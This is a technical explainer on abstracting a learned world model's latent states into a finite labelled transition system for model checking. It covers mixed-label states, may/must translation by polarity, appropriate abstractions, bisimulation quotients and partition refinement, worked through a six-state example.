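# Keeping safety labels intact when a learned world model is compressed into a finite model

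## What is a finite model of a learned world model, and what are its labels?

A learned world model is a trained model that encodes observations of an environment as internal states and predicts how those states change over time. Robots and game-playing agents use such models to plan, because they can try out actions in the model before taking them in the world. A finite model of a learned world model is a much smaller graph with finitely many states, each of which stands for a set of the learned model's internal states. A program can search this graph exhaustively and so prove that no sequence of moves in it breaks a requirement, such as never reaching an unsafe state. Labels record which basic facts, such as "unsafe" or "goal", hold in each state. How far that proof applies to the learned model depends on how the builder grouped the internal states, and in particular on how the grouping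 handled their labels.

### Inside a learned world model

An encoder turns what the agent has observed into a latent state, usually a vector of numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) writes the encoder as a function of the whole history of observations o and actions a, zₜ = φ(o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ), and the dynamics model as a probability distribution, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). The history matters because a single camera image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving.

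*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes the latent state from the state of the environment. The environment state evolves by the environment's own dynamics, while the latent state is a representation that the agent constructs from its observations and history. This construction loses information, and Kim treats the loss as a design choice. A latent state can predict future observations well and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action. Whether a situation is safe may be one of those distinctions, and the encoder may not keep it unless the training objective includes it.

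### Why the latent space needs a second compression

A model checker takes a description of a finite-state system and a requirement in temporal logic, and returns either "yes", or "no" with a counterexample (lecture slides, *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*, 2022). Most such tools deal with finite or countable state spaces, with exceptions for special classes such as timed automata (Abate, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, 2025). A space of real-valued vectors, however, has uncountably many points. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to partition the state set so that each discrete state corresponds to a set of continuous ones.

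The partition has to be coarse because the size of a finite model grows exponentially with the dimension. Cutting every coordinate into ten intervals gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁶ cells in twenty-six. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) applies its method to a 26-dimensional system controlled by a neural network. Because of this growth, the method first uses a network to compress each state into fewer numbers.

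The difficulty remains with discrete latent codes. DreamerV2, a world-model agent for Atari games, replaced its predecessor's Gaussian latents with a vector of several categorical variables, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). A code of 32 variables with 32 values each has 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, also keeps a deterministic recurrent state alongside the categorical variables, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), so the discrete code is only part of its latent state.

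*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) restates the classic result that an algorithm that visits states one at a time can check requirements in the temporal logic CTL in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the requirement. This is fast for a million states but impractical for 10⁴⁸. Symbolic methods, which represent whole sets of states as Boolean formulas, have handled more than 10¹²⁰ states. But they help only when the formulas stay compact, and there is little reason to expect compact formulas from the dynamics of a trained network.

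### States, labels and requirements

The finite model that a checker searches is a labelled transition system, and its usual name in model checking is a Kripke structure. Clarke and colleagues define it by four parts:

- S, a finite set of states.
- I ⊆ S, a non-empty set of initial states.
- R ⊆ S × S, the transition relation. A pair (s, s′) belongs to R when the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and every state has at least one such move.
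- L : S → 2^AP, the labelling function. AP is a set of atomic propositions, that is, basic yes-or-no statements about a single state, and L gives each state the set of those that are true in it.

The set L(s) is the label of s. An empty label means that every proposition is false in s. The modeller chooses the propositions to suit the requirement. For agents built on language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives "authenticated" and "budget exceeded" as examples.

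The definition does not include actions or probabilities, but the dynamics of a learned world model usually have both. To remove the actions, the modeller can either fix the agent's policy, so that the latent state determines the action, or include a move for every available action, which covers any policy but makes the graph less orderly. To remove the probabilities, the modeller records only whether each move is possible. Gaussian predictions require a cut-off for this, because they give every region of latent space a positive probability and would otherwise allow every state to move to every other.

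A run is an infinite sequence of states π₀, π₁, π₂, … in which each step is a move in R. Temporal operators turn propositions about single states into requirements on runs, and four of them are enough for most safety work:

- *next* p: p is true in π₁.
- *always* p: p is true in every πᵢ.
- *eventually* p: p is true in at least one πᵢ.
- p *until* q: q is true in some πᵢ, and p is true in every state before it.

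They can be combined freely. The same lecture slides give "always (request implies eventually grant)" for a system that must answer every request, and "(not get-message) until send-message" for a protocol in which no message may arrive before someone sends it. A system satisfies such a requirement when every run from every initial state satisfies it, so a single run that violates it is a complete counterexample, and a proof has to cover all runs.

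An example system has six states, s1 to s6, which represent latent states. The only atomic proposition is "unsafe", and the requirement is "always not unsafe".

| State | Can move to | Label |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (start) | s2 | empty |
| s2 | s3 | empty |
| s3 | s1 (in the variant, also s4) | empty |
| s4 | s5 | empty |
| s5 | s6 | unsafe |
| s6 | s6 | empty |

In the basic version there is a single run from the start, and it goes round s1, s2, s3 for ever. The states s4, s5 and s6 belong to the system, but no run from s1 gets to them. The variant adds one move, from s3 to s4. Now a run can leave the loop at s3, pass through s5 and stay in s6 from then on. (The move from s6 to itself is there because every state needs a successor.)

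### Grouping states by existential abstraction

To shrink a system like this one, the builder chooses an abstraction function h, which assigns every concrete state to one of a smaller set of abstract states. Each abstract state stands for all the concrete states assigned to it, which are called its members. The standard rule for defining the smaller system's initial states and transitions goes back to *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994). An abstract state is initial if at least one of its members is initial, and abstract state A has a transition to abstract state B if at least one member of A can move to at least one member of B. This is called existential abstraction because it requires only that such members exist.

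The 2003 paper uses a traffic light as an example. The light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and h merges green and yellow into one abstract state, "go". Red has a transition to "go" because red can turn green, and "go" has a transition to red because yellow can turn red. But "go" also has a transition to itself, because green can turn yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, even though the real light always returns to red.

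The finite model has extra behaviour, but it never lacks behaviour that the concrete system has. If π₀, π₁, π₂, … is a concrete run from an initial state, then h(π₀) is initial by the first half of the rule. Each concrete move from πᵢ to πᵢ₊₁ puts a transition from h(πᵢ) to h(πᵢ₊₁) into the abstract system, so h(π₀), h(π₁), h(π₂), … is an abstract run. Therefore, if no abstract run reaches a certain set of abstract states, no concrete run reaches any concrete state that h maps into that set. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) states the result in this form and adds that the converse fails, since an abstract path may have no corresponding concrete path.

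Clarke, Grumberg and Long count any abstract system as an approximation of the concrete one if it has at least the initial states and transitions that the rule requires. Extra transitions make the abstract system less precise, but the proof remains sound. This tolerance is nearly necessary for neural dynamics, because nobody can list exactly where a trained network sends a region of latent space, but software can often compute a larger region that is guaranteed to contain the exact one.

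Abstract states need labels as well as transitions, because the checker uses labels to evaluate requirements. In the 2003 paper, an abstract state's label is the union of its members' labels. This union describes each member correctly if they all have the same label. If their labels differ, the abstract state is mixed. The paper's guarantee that a requirement proved for all abstract runs also holds for all concrete runs then no longer applies, because it assumes that the members agree on every atomic proposition in the requirement.

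### From environment to latent state, from latent state to abstract state

A finite model of a learned world model is the result of two compressions, usually carried out by different people with different aims. The encoder does the first during training, mapping environment states to latent states by way of observations. The abstraction function does the second when somebody wants to verify something. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) write the first map as Φ, the camera or other sensor followed by the encoder, and compose it with a map that assigns latent states to cells. If we call the second map h, the composite h∘Φ sends an environment state x to the abstract state h(Φ(x)). Refining h can separate latent states that a coarser h merged, but not environment states that share a latent state.

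The first compression also affects the transitions. Reed and colleagues point out that when several environment states share one latent state, their successors may have different latent states. A latent state can therefore have many successors even if each environment state has exactly one. To account for this, they model the latent dynamics with a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction, and base their finite transition system on this model.

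With two compressions, labels can be defined at different levels, most often in the environment. Reed and colleagues start from goal and unsafe regions in the original state space and must map them into latent space before checking anything. Mootz and colleagues take their labels from simulated outcomes in a visual navigation task. They count a state as unsafe if a fixed backup policy can no longer steer the robot to safety from there, so the state just before an unavoidable crash is unsafe even though no collision has happened yet. Their states also record whether a collision happened during the last action, because the labels would otherwise miss collisions between time steps.

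The alternative is to define the label on the latent state itself, for example by training a classifier that reads the latent vector and outputs "unsafe" when its score is above some threshold. This conveniently makes the label a function of the latent state by construction, but "unsafe" then means only that the score is above the threshold, so a proof about the label is a proof about the classifier. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the latents of a world model typically have no physical meaning, so a guarantee over a set of latents leaves open which real conditions it covers. Their model avoids this problem by tying each latent to a physical quantity with a known range. Under either definition, an abstract state's label has to be derived from the labels of the latent states it contains.

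### Which system the verdict is about

If the checker reports that the finite model satisfies "always not unsafe", and the members of each abstract state all have the same labels, then no run of the learned model reaches a latent state labeled "unsafe". The graph's transitions come from the learned dynamics, so if those dynamics are wrong, the proof still holds for the learned model but may not hold for the environment.

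*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) sets a strict standard, calling a latent world model faithful only if it meets two conditions. First, for every state and action, encoding the state and then predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding its new state. Second, no two environment states may share a latent state. The paper tests three model families, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three deliberately simple control tasks, and concludes that none of them solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. Some agents earned high rewards even though their latent predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the predictions of models trained on images diverged from the recorded trajectory within 30 control steps,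 or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

A safety check does not need everything in that definition. The encoder may merge environment states, as long as the merged states agree on every property used in the requirement and the model allows for all their successors. But the check does need predictions that are correct or have errors within known limits, and the failures on CartPole are failures of prediction. A verdict applies only to the learned model unless the prediction error has a known bound, in which case the verdict can carry over to the environment if the proof keeps a suitable margin from the unsafe states.

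In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes abstraction as a contract between the learned model and the true environment, one that needs continual recalibration. The paper's example is a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. A finite model built from that world model would also treat the shortcut as safe, however carefully its builder kept states with different labels apart.

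## What goes wrong when an abstract state mixes safe and unsafe states?

A model checker reads one label for each abstract state. If the members of an abstract state have different labels, the builder must choose one, and every simple rule for choosing leads to a wrong verdict on some system. For instance, suppose the builder groups the states of the six-state example as A = {s1}, B = {s2}, C = {s3, s4, s5} and D = {s6}. Only s5 is unsafe, so C is a mixed state.

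Under existential abstraction, A has a transition to B, and B has one to C. C has transitions to A (because s3 can move to s1), to itself (s4 can move to s5) and to D (s5 can move to s6). D has a transition to itself. The variant's extra move, from s3 to s4, stays inside C and adds no transition, because C already has one to itself. The basic system and the variant therefore have the same finite model. Yet "always not unsafe" is true of the basic system, whose only run cycles through s1, s2 and s3, and false of the variant, where a run can continue from s3 to s4 and s5. The checker will return the same verdict for both systems, so it will be wrong about one of them, whatever label C has.

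### Three labels for one mixed state

The builder could give C the label that most of its members have. Only one of the three is unsafe, so the majority label is empty. Picking s3 as a representative and copying its label gives the same result. No abstract state is then labelled unsafe, and the checker returns "yes". For the variant, this is a false proof because the requirement holds in the finite model but fails in the concrete system.

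The union rule, which Clarke and colleagues use, labels C "unsafe" because one of its members is unsafe. The checker returns "no" and gives the path A, B, C as its counterexample. This verdict is right for the variant, but for the basic system the counterexample is spurious, since no concrete run matches the violation. The real run passes through A, B and C in the concrete states s1, s2 and s3, and s3 is safe.

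Mixing safe and unsafe states can also make a tool that checks counterexamples accept a false one. Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* describes an algorithm that accepts an abstract path as a real counterexample if some concrete path runs through the same abstract states. This test is valid if, as Grumberg assumes, each concrete state satisfies the same atomic formulas as its abstract state. Because C is mixed, that assumption fails, and the algorithm would accept s1, s2, s3 as a violation although all three states are safe.

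The intersection rule keeps only the propositions true in every member. It gives C an empty label, which leads to the same false proof as the majority rule.

Whether the union rule is the cautious choice depends on the requirement. Let "goal" be true only in s4, and let the requirement be "eventually goal". The basic system fails this requirement because its run loops through s1, s2, s3 and never reaches s4. The union rule puts "goal" in C's label, and every abstract run passes through C, so the checker returns a false proof that the requirement holds. The intersection rule leaves "goal" out of the label and gives the correct verdict.

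| Rule for labelling C | "Always not unsafe", basic system (true) | "Always not unsafe", variant (false) | "Eventually goal", basic system (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes, correct | yes, **false proof** | no, correct |
| Union | no, spurious counterexample | no, correct | yes, **false proof** |
| Intersection | yes, correct | yes, **false proof** | no, correct |

The majority rule gets the last column right only by luck. If "goal" were also true in s5, it would be true in two of the three members, and the majority rule would produce a false proof there too.

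### How mixed states arise in practice

Mixed states are likely whenever a builder groups latent vectors by distance alone. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) examined recurrent networks trained to recognise regular languages, where the correct grouping is known because each language has a finite automaton. Classifiers could usually separate the hidden vectors by automaton state, but clusters found without labels could cross state boundaries. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) grouped a transformer's activations into four clusters and named each after one hidden state of a known process, using the best match on a calibration set. This is a sensible way to measure how well clusters recover known states, as the paper set out to do, but the names would have much the same weakness as the majority rule if they were used as labels in a safety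 proof.

Regular grids have the same problem. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a simulated unicycle that must stay at least 5 units from an obstacle centred at (25, 25) in an area of 50 by 40 units. Ten intervals along each axis give position cells of 5 by 4 units. Six of these cells overlap the forbidden disc, and none lies wholly inside it. If "unsafe" means "too close to the obstacle", the intersection rule labels none of the six unsafe, and the obstacle disappears from the finite model. A majority rule based on area labels four cells unsafe and misses the other two, although about 28% of each is forbidden. The union rule labels all six unsafe. A finer grid would make the mixed cells smaller, but some would always remain because rectangles cannot follow a circle exactly.

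Some work assumes that no abstract state mixes safe and unsafe states. For example, *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) takes the goal and unsafe sets to be aligned with the partition "without loss of generality". This assumption is easy to meet when the regions have flat sides and the builder can cut along them, but harder when the boundary is a circle or the decision surface of a neural classifier.

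### Polarity decides which error is safe

The false proofs in the table all occur because C's label made the requirement easier to satisfy than its members did. Leaving out "unsafe" makes "always not unsafe" easier to satisfy, and adding "goal" makes "eventually goal" easier to satisfy. To avoid false proofs, the builder should over-approximate propositions that must stay false, counting them as true if any member satisfies them. The builder should under-approximate propositions that must become true, counting them as true only if every member satisfies them. Reed and colleagues do this in their learned latent space, over-approximating the unsafe set and under-approximating the goal.

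In a longer requirement, it may not be obvious whether a proposition helps satisfy it by being true or by being false. Rewriting the requirement in negation normal form, where every negation stands directly in front of an atomic proposition, makes this clear. "Not always p" becomes "eventually not p", "not next p" becomes "next not p", and "p implies q" becomes "not p, or q". (Negating *until* requires another operator, *release*.) A proposition then has positive polarity where it stands alone and negative polarity where it follows a "not". Skipping this step is risky because negations deep inside a formula can turn an over-approximation into an under-approximation and make the abstraction unsafe, as *TCTL Inevitability Analysis of Dense-time Systems* warns in its treatment of real-time systems.

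Peper and colleagues turn the rule into a mechanical translation, which replaces each proposition p by two propositions about abstract states:

- *may-p* is true in an abstract state if at least one member satisfies p.
- *must-p* is true in an abstract state if every member satisfies p.

In the rewritten requirement, p becomes must-p wherever it is positive, and "not p" becomes "not may-p". The temporal operators stay as they are.

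This translation is sound. For any concrete run π₀, π₁, …, the corresponding abstract run is h(π₀), h(π₁), …. Because πᵢ is a member of h(πᵢ), p is true in πᵢ if must-p is true in h(πᵢ), and p is false in πᵢ if may-p is false in h(πᵢ). So the concrete run satisfies every "p" or "not p" that the abstract run satisfies at the same position. Formulas built from these with *and*, *or*, *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until* never change from true to false when more of their parts become true. So if the abstract run satisfies the translated requirement, the concrete run satisfies the original one.

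A "no" for the finite model does not guarantee that the concrete system violates the requirement. Peper and colleagues write at one point that failure in the finite model is equivalent to failure in the concrete system. This is a slip, since they also describe spurious behaviour, where the finite model violates a requirement that the concrete system satisfies.

The unicycle must stay in bounds and clear of the obstacle *until* it is within 8 units of its goal. All the propositions here are positive, so they all get the "must" version, and a cell counts as clear only if the whole cell is clear. If the builder had used the proposition "too close" instead of "clear", it would have been negated and got the "may" version. The same six cells would have failed, so the wording does not affect the result as long as the builder applies the rule. Peper and colleagues list a faulty translation of the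 requirement among four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders.

The idea of translating the requirement together with the system is much older. Kesten and Pnueli gave a general recipe in *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction* and showed that it is sound. Pnueli's 2008 version, in *Using Abstraction to Verify Arbitrary Temporal Properties*, applies the "must" rule to the largest parts of the requirement that contain no temporal operator, instead of to single propositions. This can be more precise. Suppose half the members of an abstract state satisfy only "parked" and the other half only "charging". Every member then satisfies "parked or charging". Pnueli's version keeps this fact, but translating one proposition at a time loses it, because neither must-parked nor must-charging is true of the abstract state.

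A builder can also make the labelling function itself conservative. Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, defines the ε-strengthening of a labelling, which keeps a proposition at a point x only if the proposition is true at every point within distance ε of x. If ε is at least the distance from a cell's centre to its farthest corner, everything in the centre's strengthened label is true throughout the cell, so labelling the cell by its centre is sound for positive propositions. Liu also uses strengthening to cover the time between samples. If the system moves at speed M at most, with a disturbance of at most δ and a sampling period τ, it is never more than (M + δ)τ/2 from the nearest sampled state. With an ε of that size, a proposition that holds at the samples under the strengthened labelling also holds between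 them.

### When one proposition has both polarities

No single label is safe when a requirement uses the same proposition both positively and negatively. For example, "once docked, stay docked" means "always (docked implies next docked)", which in negation normal form is "always (not docked, or next docked)".

Take the variant again, let "docked" be true only in s4, and group the states as {s1}, {s2}, {s3} and {s4, s5, s6}. The run that passes from s4 to s5 breaks the requirement, because it leaves the dock after one step. Now consider the two possible labels for {s4, s5, s6}:

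- If the label contains "docked", the abstract state's only successor is itself, which is also docked, so the checker returns "yes".
- If the label does not contain "docked", no abstract state is docked, and the requirement holds trivially.

Both verdicts are false proofs, and a single yes-or-no proposition allows only those two. Using two propositions solves the problem. In {s4, s5, s6}, may-docked is true and must-docked is false, so the translated requirement "always (not may-docked, or next must-docked)" correctly fails.

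Grumberg stores the same information in one label by allowing it to contain negated propositions. The label of an abstract state contains "docked" if all members are docked, "not docked" if none are, and neither if only some are. Leaving out both amounts to a third truth value, "unknown".

### The condition that merged states agree

None of these precautions is necessary if the partition has no mixed states, because may-p and must-p are then the same. Clarke and colleagues make this a condition on the abstraction function. They call h *appropriate* for a requirement φ if, for every atomic subformula f of φ and all concrete states d and e,

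h(d) = h(e) implies that d satisfies f exactly when e satisfies f.

Proposition 3.1 shows that, as a result, all members of an abstract state have the same label, and the abstract state inherits it. This label is *consistent*, meaning that every member satisfies everything in it. The union rule is then harmless, whereas in the mixed state C the union label contains "unsafe", which s3 and s4 do not satisfy.

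The soundness proof goes through a relation called simulation. A system M′ simulates a system M if one can pair states of M with states of M′ so that three things hold:

- Every initial state of M has an initial partner in M′.
- Partners have the same label, as far as the propositions of M′ are concerned.
- Whenever a state of M can move to some s₁, its partner can move to a partner of s₁.

By Lemma 3.2, the finite model simulates the concrete system if h is appropriate for φ and the concrete system's labels contain only propositions from φ. The proof pairs each concrete state s with h(s). The conditions on initial states and moves follow from the definition of existential abstraction, whatever the labels are. Only the condition on labels uses agreement. This condition requires s and h(s) to have the same label, which Proposition 3.1 guarantees. The mixed state C violates the label condition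 because the pairing contains both (s3, C) and (s5, C), and C's label cannot equal both the empty set and {unsafe}.

By Theorem 3.3, if h is appropriate for φ and the finite model satisfies φ, then the concrete system also satisfies φ. The theorem covers all requirements in ACTL\*, a logic whose formulas describe what holds on all paths and negate only atomic propositions. To see why it holds for requirements on runs, suppose a concrete run violates φ. The corresponding abstract run has the same label at every position, and whether a run satisfies φ depends only on its sequence of labels. The abstract run therefore violates φ too, and the checker finds a violation. This rules out false proofs, but the checker can still report spurious counterexamples unless the abstraction meets a stronger condition, such as bisimulation.

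Agreement is sufficient for soundness but not necessary. In the basic system, the majority label gave the right verdict even though C was mixed, because no run reaches s5. Pairing only the reachable states s1, s2 and s3 with A, B and C gives a valid simulation. But a builder who already knew which states were reachable would have little need for the model checker, so in practice the labels must agree across every member that the builder cannot rule out as unreachable.

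The condition has several names. In *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025) call such a partition "label-preserving" or "observation-preserving", and they give the finite model a labelling function only when the partition has this property. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) uses "proposition preserving". Liu uses the same term for a weaker condition, under which the abstract label only has to be contained in the concrete one. This is enough for positive propositions but not for negative ones. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) does not name the condition, but it defines the label of the abstract state f(s) as L(s), which makes sense only if all the states that f merges have the same label.

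### Which propositions have to agree

Merged states have to agree only on the propositions in the requirement, so a partition can be very coarse and still be appropriate. In Pnueli's example, a program starts a counter y at zero and keeps increasing it, and the requirement is that y eventually becomes positive and stays positive. The abstraction keeps only the sign of y. It merges all positive integers into one abstract state, but "y > 0" is true for each of them, and the checker proves the requirement.

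A requirement with k atomic propositions allows at most 2ᵏ different labels, so an appropriate partition never needs more than 2ᵏ abstract states, whatever the dimension of the latent space. For "always not unsafe", two are enough. But the smallest partition is rarely useful. In the six-state system, it would merge s1, s2, s3, s4 and s6. Because s4 can move to s5, the checker would then report a violation even in the basic version.

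For this reason Clarke and colleagues start with a finer partition, which merges two states only if they agree on both the atomic formulas in the requirement and the conditions that control the program's branching. Agreement on the atomic formulas makes the abstraction appropriate, and agreement on the branching conditions keeps the finite model closer to the program's real behaviour. In a small example by Grumberg, this construction reduces a program with four two-valued variables from 16 concrete states to six abstract states.

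A grouping that meets the condition for one requirement may not meet it for another. Splitting C into {s3, s4} and {s5} makes the grouping appropriate for "always not unsafe". But if the builder reuses this finite model to check "eventually goal", with "goal" true only in s4, then {s3, s4} is a mixed state and the union rule again gives a false proof. Every abstract run passes through {s3, s4}, which is now labeled "goal", but the basic system's only run never reaches s4.

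## Does keeping labels apart make the finite model exact?

Keeping labels apart does not make the finite model exact. The basic six-state system can be grouped as {s1}, {s2}, {s3, s4}, {s5}, {s6}. Only s5 is unsafe, so every abstract state has a single label, and a "yes" from the model checker would be trustworthy. But the checker returns "no". Since s3 can move to s1 and s4 can move to s5, existential abstraction gives {s3, s4} one transition to {s1} and another to {s5}. An abstract run can then go from {s1} through {s2} and {s3, s4} to the unsafe state {s5}. No concrete run does this, because it enters the pair at s3 and can only go back to s1.

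For a requirement about all runs, such as "always not unsafe", the result is a spurious counterexample. The result can be worse for a requirement that some run exists. Suppose s5 is a charging station instead of a hazard, and the requirement is that at least one run reaches it. The finite model has such a run but the basic system does not, so the finite model gives a false proof even though no abstract state is mixed.

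### Equal labels and matching moves

Both errors arise because s3 and s4 have the same label but different moves. A *bisimulation* excludes such pairs. It is an equivalence relation on the concrete states in which any two related states s and t meet two conditions:

- L(s) = L(t).
- If s can move to a state s′, then t can move to some state t′ that is related to s′.

An equivalence is symmetric, so the second condition also applies to the moves of t. States s3 and s4 fail this condition because s3 has no move that matches the move from s4 to s5. The only move from s3 leads to s1, which has a different label from s5.

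The *quotient* merges each class of related states into one abstract state and uses the existential rule for transitions. A transition from A to B in the quotient means that every member of A can move to some member of B, whereas in an arbitrary grouping it means only that at least one member can. Any abstract run therefore has a concrete counterpart, which starts at an initial member of the first abstract state and can follow each abstract transition from whichever member it has reached. The two runs have the same labels at every position, so every counterexample in the quotient is real. Every concrete run also has an abstract counterpart, so the quotient and the concrete system satisfy exactly the same requirements on runs.

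The label condition is necessary. Without it, putting all states into one class would give a bisimulation of any system in which every state has a successor, because any move would match any other. All six states of the example would become one abstract state with a transition to itself. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2022) notes the same effect in deterministic systems, where a partition that starts with all states in one block needs no refinement.

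With the label condition, the coarsest bisimulation of the basic system has three classes, {s1, s2, s3, s6}, {s4} and {s5}. The state s6 is in the same class as the loop states s1, s2 and s3 because a run from any of the four never visits a state labelled "unsafe". The quotient starts in this class and never leaves it, so the checker correctly returns "yes". This model is smaller than the earlier four-state model, which separated s1, s2 and s6 even though they behave alike. The earlier model also merged s3, s4 and s5, which behave differently, into the mixed state C.

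### Partition refinement

For a finite system, partition refinement computes the coarsest bisimulation. Martens, Groote and colleagues (2021), in *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions*, describe a version based on the algorithm of Kanellakis and Smolka:

1. Group the states by label, and put every block of this partition on a waiting list.
2. Take a block off the list as the *splitter*, and find all states that can move into it.
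3. Split every block in which some states can move into the splitter and others cannot. Put both parts on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The partition is then *stable*, meaning that for any two blocks, either every state in the first can move into the second or none can.

In the basic system, the starting partition is {s5} and {s1, s2, s3, s4, s6}. The splitter {s5} separates s4 from the large block because only s4 can move into {s5}. The splitter {s4} divides no block because no state can move to s4. The splitter {s1, s2, s3, s6} also divides no block, since all four of its members can move into it, s5 can too, and s4, which cannot, is already in its own block. The algorithm stops with the three classes above.

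The variant has one more move, from s3 to s4, and the result is very different:

| Splitter | States that can move into it | Partition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {s5} | s4 | {s5}, {s4}, {s1, s2, s3, s6} |
| {s4} | s3 | {s5}, {s4}, {s3}, {s1, s2, s6} |
| {s3} | s2 | {s5}, {s4}, {s3}, {s2}, {s1, s6} |
| {s2} | s1 | six separate states |

Each loop state needs a different number of steps to reach s5, so bisimulation merges none of them, and the quotient is as large as the original system. *Endpoint Sufficiency Behavioral Quotients* (2026) gives the number of states minus the number of starting blocks as an upper limit on the number of rounds that split a block. Here that limit is 6 − 2 = 4, and the variant needs all four rounds.

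Checking the requirement "always not unsafe" doesn't need this much exactness. The variant violates this requirement, and a sound finite model cannot prove a false requirement, so even the two-state model {s1, s2, s3, s4, s6}, {s5} gives the right verdict. Its counterexample may be misleading, though, because it suggests the robot can become unsafe in a single step from the start.

Labels enter the algorithm only in step 1. *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) describes bisimilarity as the coarsest stable refinement of the partition given by the labelling. If the builder leaves a proposition out of step 1, the later steps might not separate states that differ on it. Reusing the quotient for a requirement that includes that proposition can therefore bring back mixed states. The builder can fix this by splitting each class by the new proposition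 and resuming the refinement from there.

The algorithm of Kanellakis and Smolka takes time proportional to nm for n states and m transitions. Paige and Tarjan reduced this to m log n. Groote and colleagues explain that when a block splits, the faster algorithm leaves the largest part in place and moves only the smaller parts. Each move at least halves the size of the state's block, so no state moves more than log₂ n times. For a million states and ten million transitions, nm is 10¹³, while m log₂ n is about 2 × 10⁸. Groote and colleagues also prove that no sequential algorithm based on partition refinement can do better than (m + n) log n in the worst case. These methods need a list of all the states, so they can't be used on a DreamerV2 code.

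### Which requirements carry over, and in which direction

The logic CTL\* can express requirements about all runs, requirements that some run exists, and nested combinations of the two, such as "From every reachable state, some run leads back to the charging station." *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) points out that the all-runs part of CTL\*, called ACTL\*, includes linear temporal logic (LTL). The requirements on runs used so far are in LTL.

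If the finite model simulates the concrete system, any ACTL\* requirement that holds in the finite model also holds in the concrete system, but one that fails in the finite model may still hold in the concrete system. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates the classic theorem that bisimilar systems satisfy the same CTL\* requirements, so with bisimulation both results carry over.

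*Simulation equivalence* lies between these two and merges two states when each simulates the other. *An efficient simulation algorithm based on abstract interpretation* (2007) states that its quotient preserves ACTL\* in both directions, so it is exact for every LTL requirement. It can also be smaller than the bisimulation quotient. For example, suppose the variant has two more safe states, u and t, where u can move to s1 or s6 and t can move only to s1. State s1 simulates s6 because a run that circles the loop has the same labels as a run that stays in s6, so u and t simulate each other. They are not bisimilar, because only u can move in one step to a state from which "unsafe" cannot be reached. No requirement about all runs can express this difference, because it concerns whether a move exists.

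Bisimulation is both sufficient and necessary for preserving all CTL formulas. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* restates the known result that, when every state has finitely many successors, two states satisfy the same CTL formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. Any grouping coarser than bisimilarity therefore merges two states that differ on some CTL formula.

### Stutter bisimulation

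Much of the detail that bisimulation keeps is a count of steps. Suppose that in the basic system, a corridor of k safe states ends at s4, which leads to s5. Each corridor state is a different number of steps from s5 and needs its own class, so the quotient has k + 2 abstract states, or 102 for a corridor of 100 states.

*Stutter bisimulation* ignores steps that change nothing visible. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate et al.) defines it as a label-respecting partition with a condition on whole runs. If states s and t share a class, then for every run from s there must be a run from t such that both can be cut into finite, non-empty pieces, with corresponding pieces staying in the same class. Corresponding pieces can differ in length, so all corridor states belong in one class even if one run spends ninety steps in the corridor and another only two. The stutter quotient has three abstract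 states, however long the corridor is.

This compression does not preserve the *next* operator. "Next unsafe" is true in s4 and false in the corridor state before it, so their shared abstract state has no correct answer. Every CTL\* requirement without *next* has the same answer in the quotient as in the concrete system. A stutter quotient can therefore show that a robot always brakes eventually, but not that it brakes within five time steps, because counting steps requires *next*.

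The quotient also needs a different rule for transitions from an abstract state to itself. Under existential abstraction, the corridor would have such a transition because one corridor state can move to another. An abstract run could then stay in the corridor forever, which no concrete run can do. Abate and colleagues include a transition from an abstract state to itself only if every member of that state can move to another member or to itself. The last corridor state can move only to s5, so the corridor has no such transition. The same rule removes the transition that let the traffic light stay on "go" forever, because yellow can only turn red.

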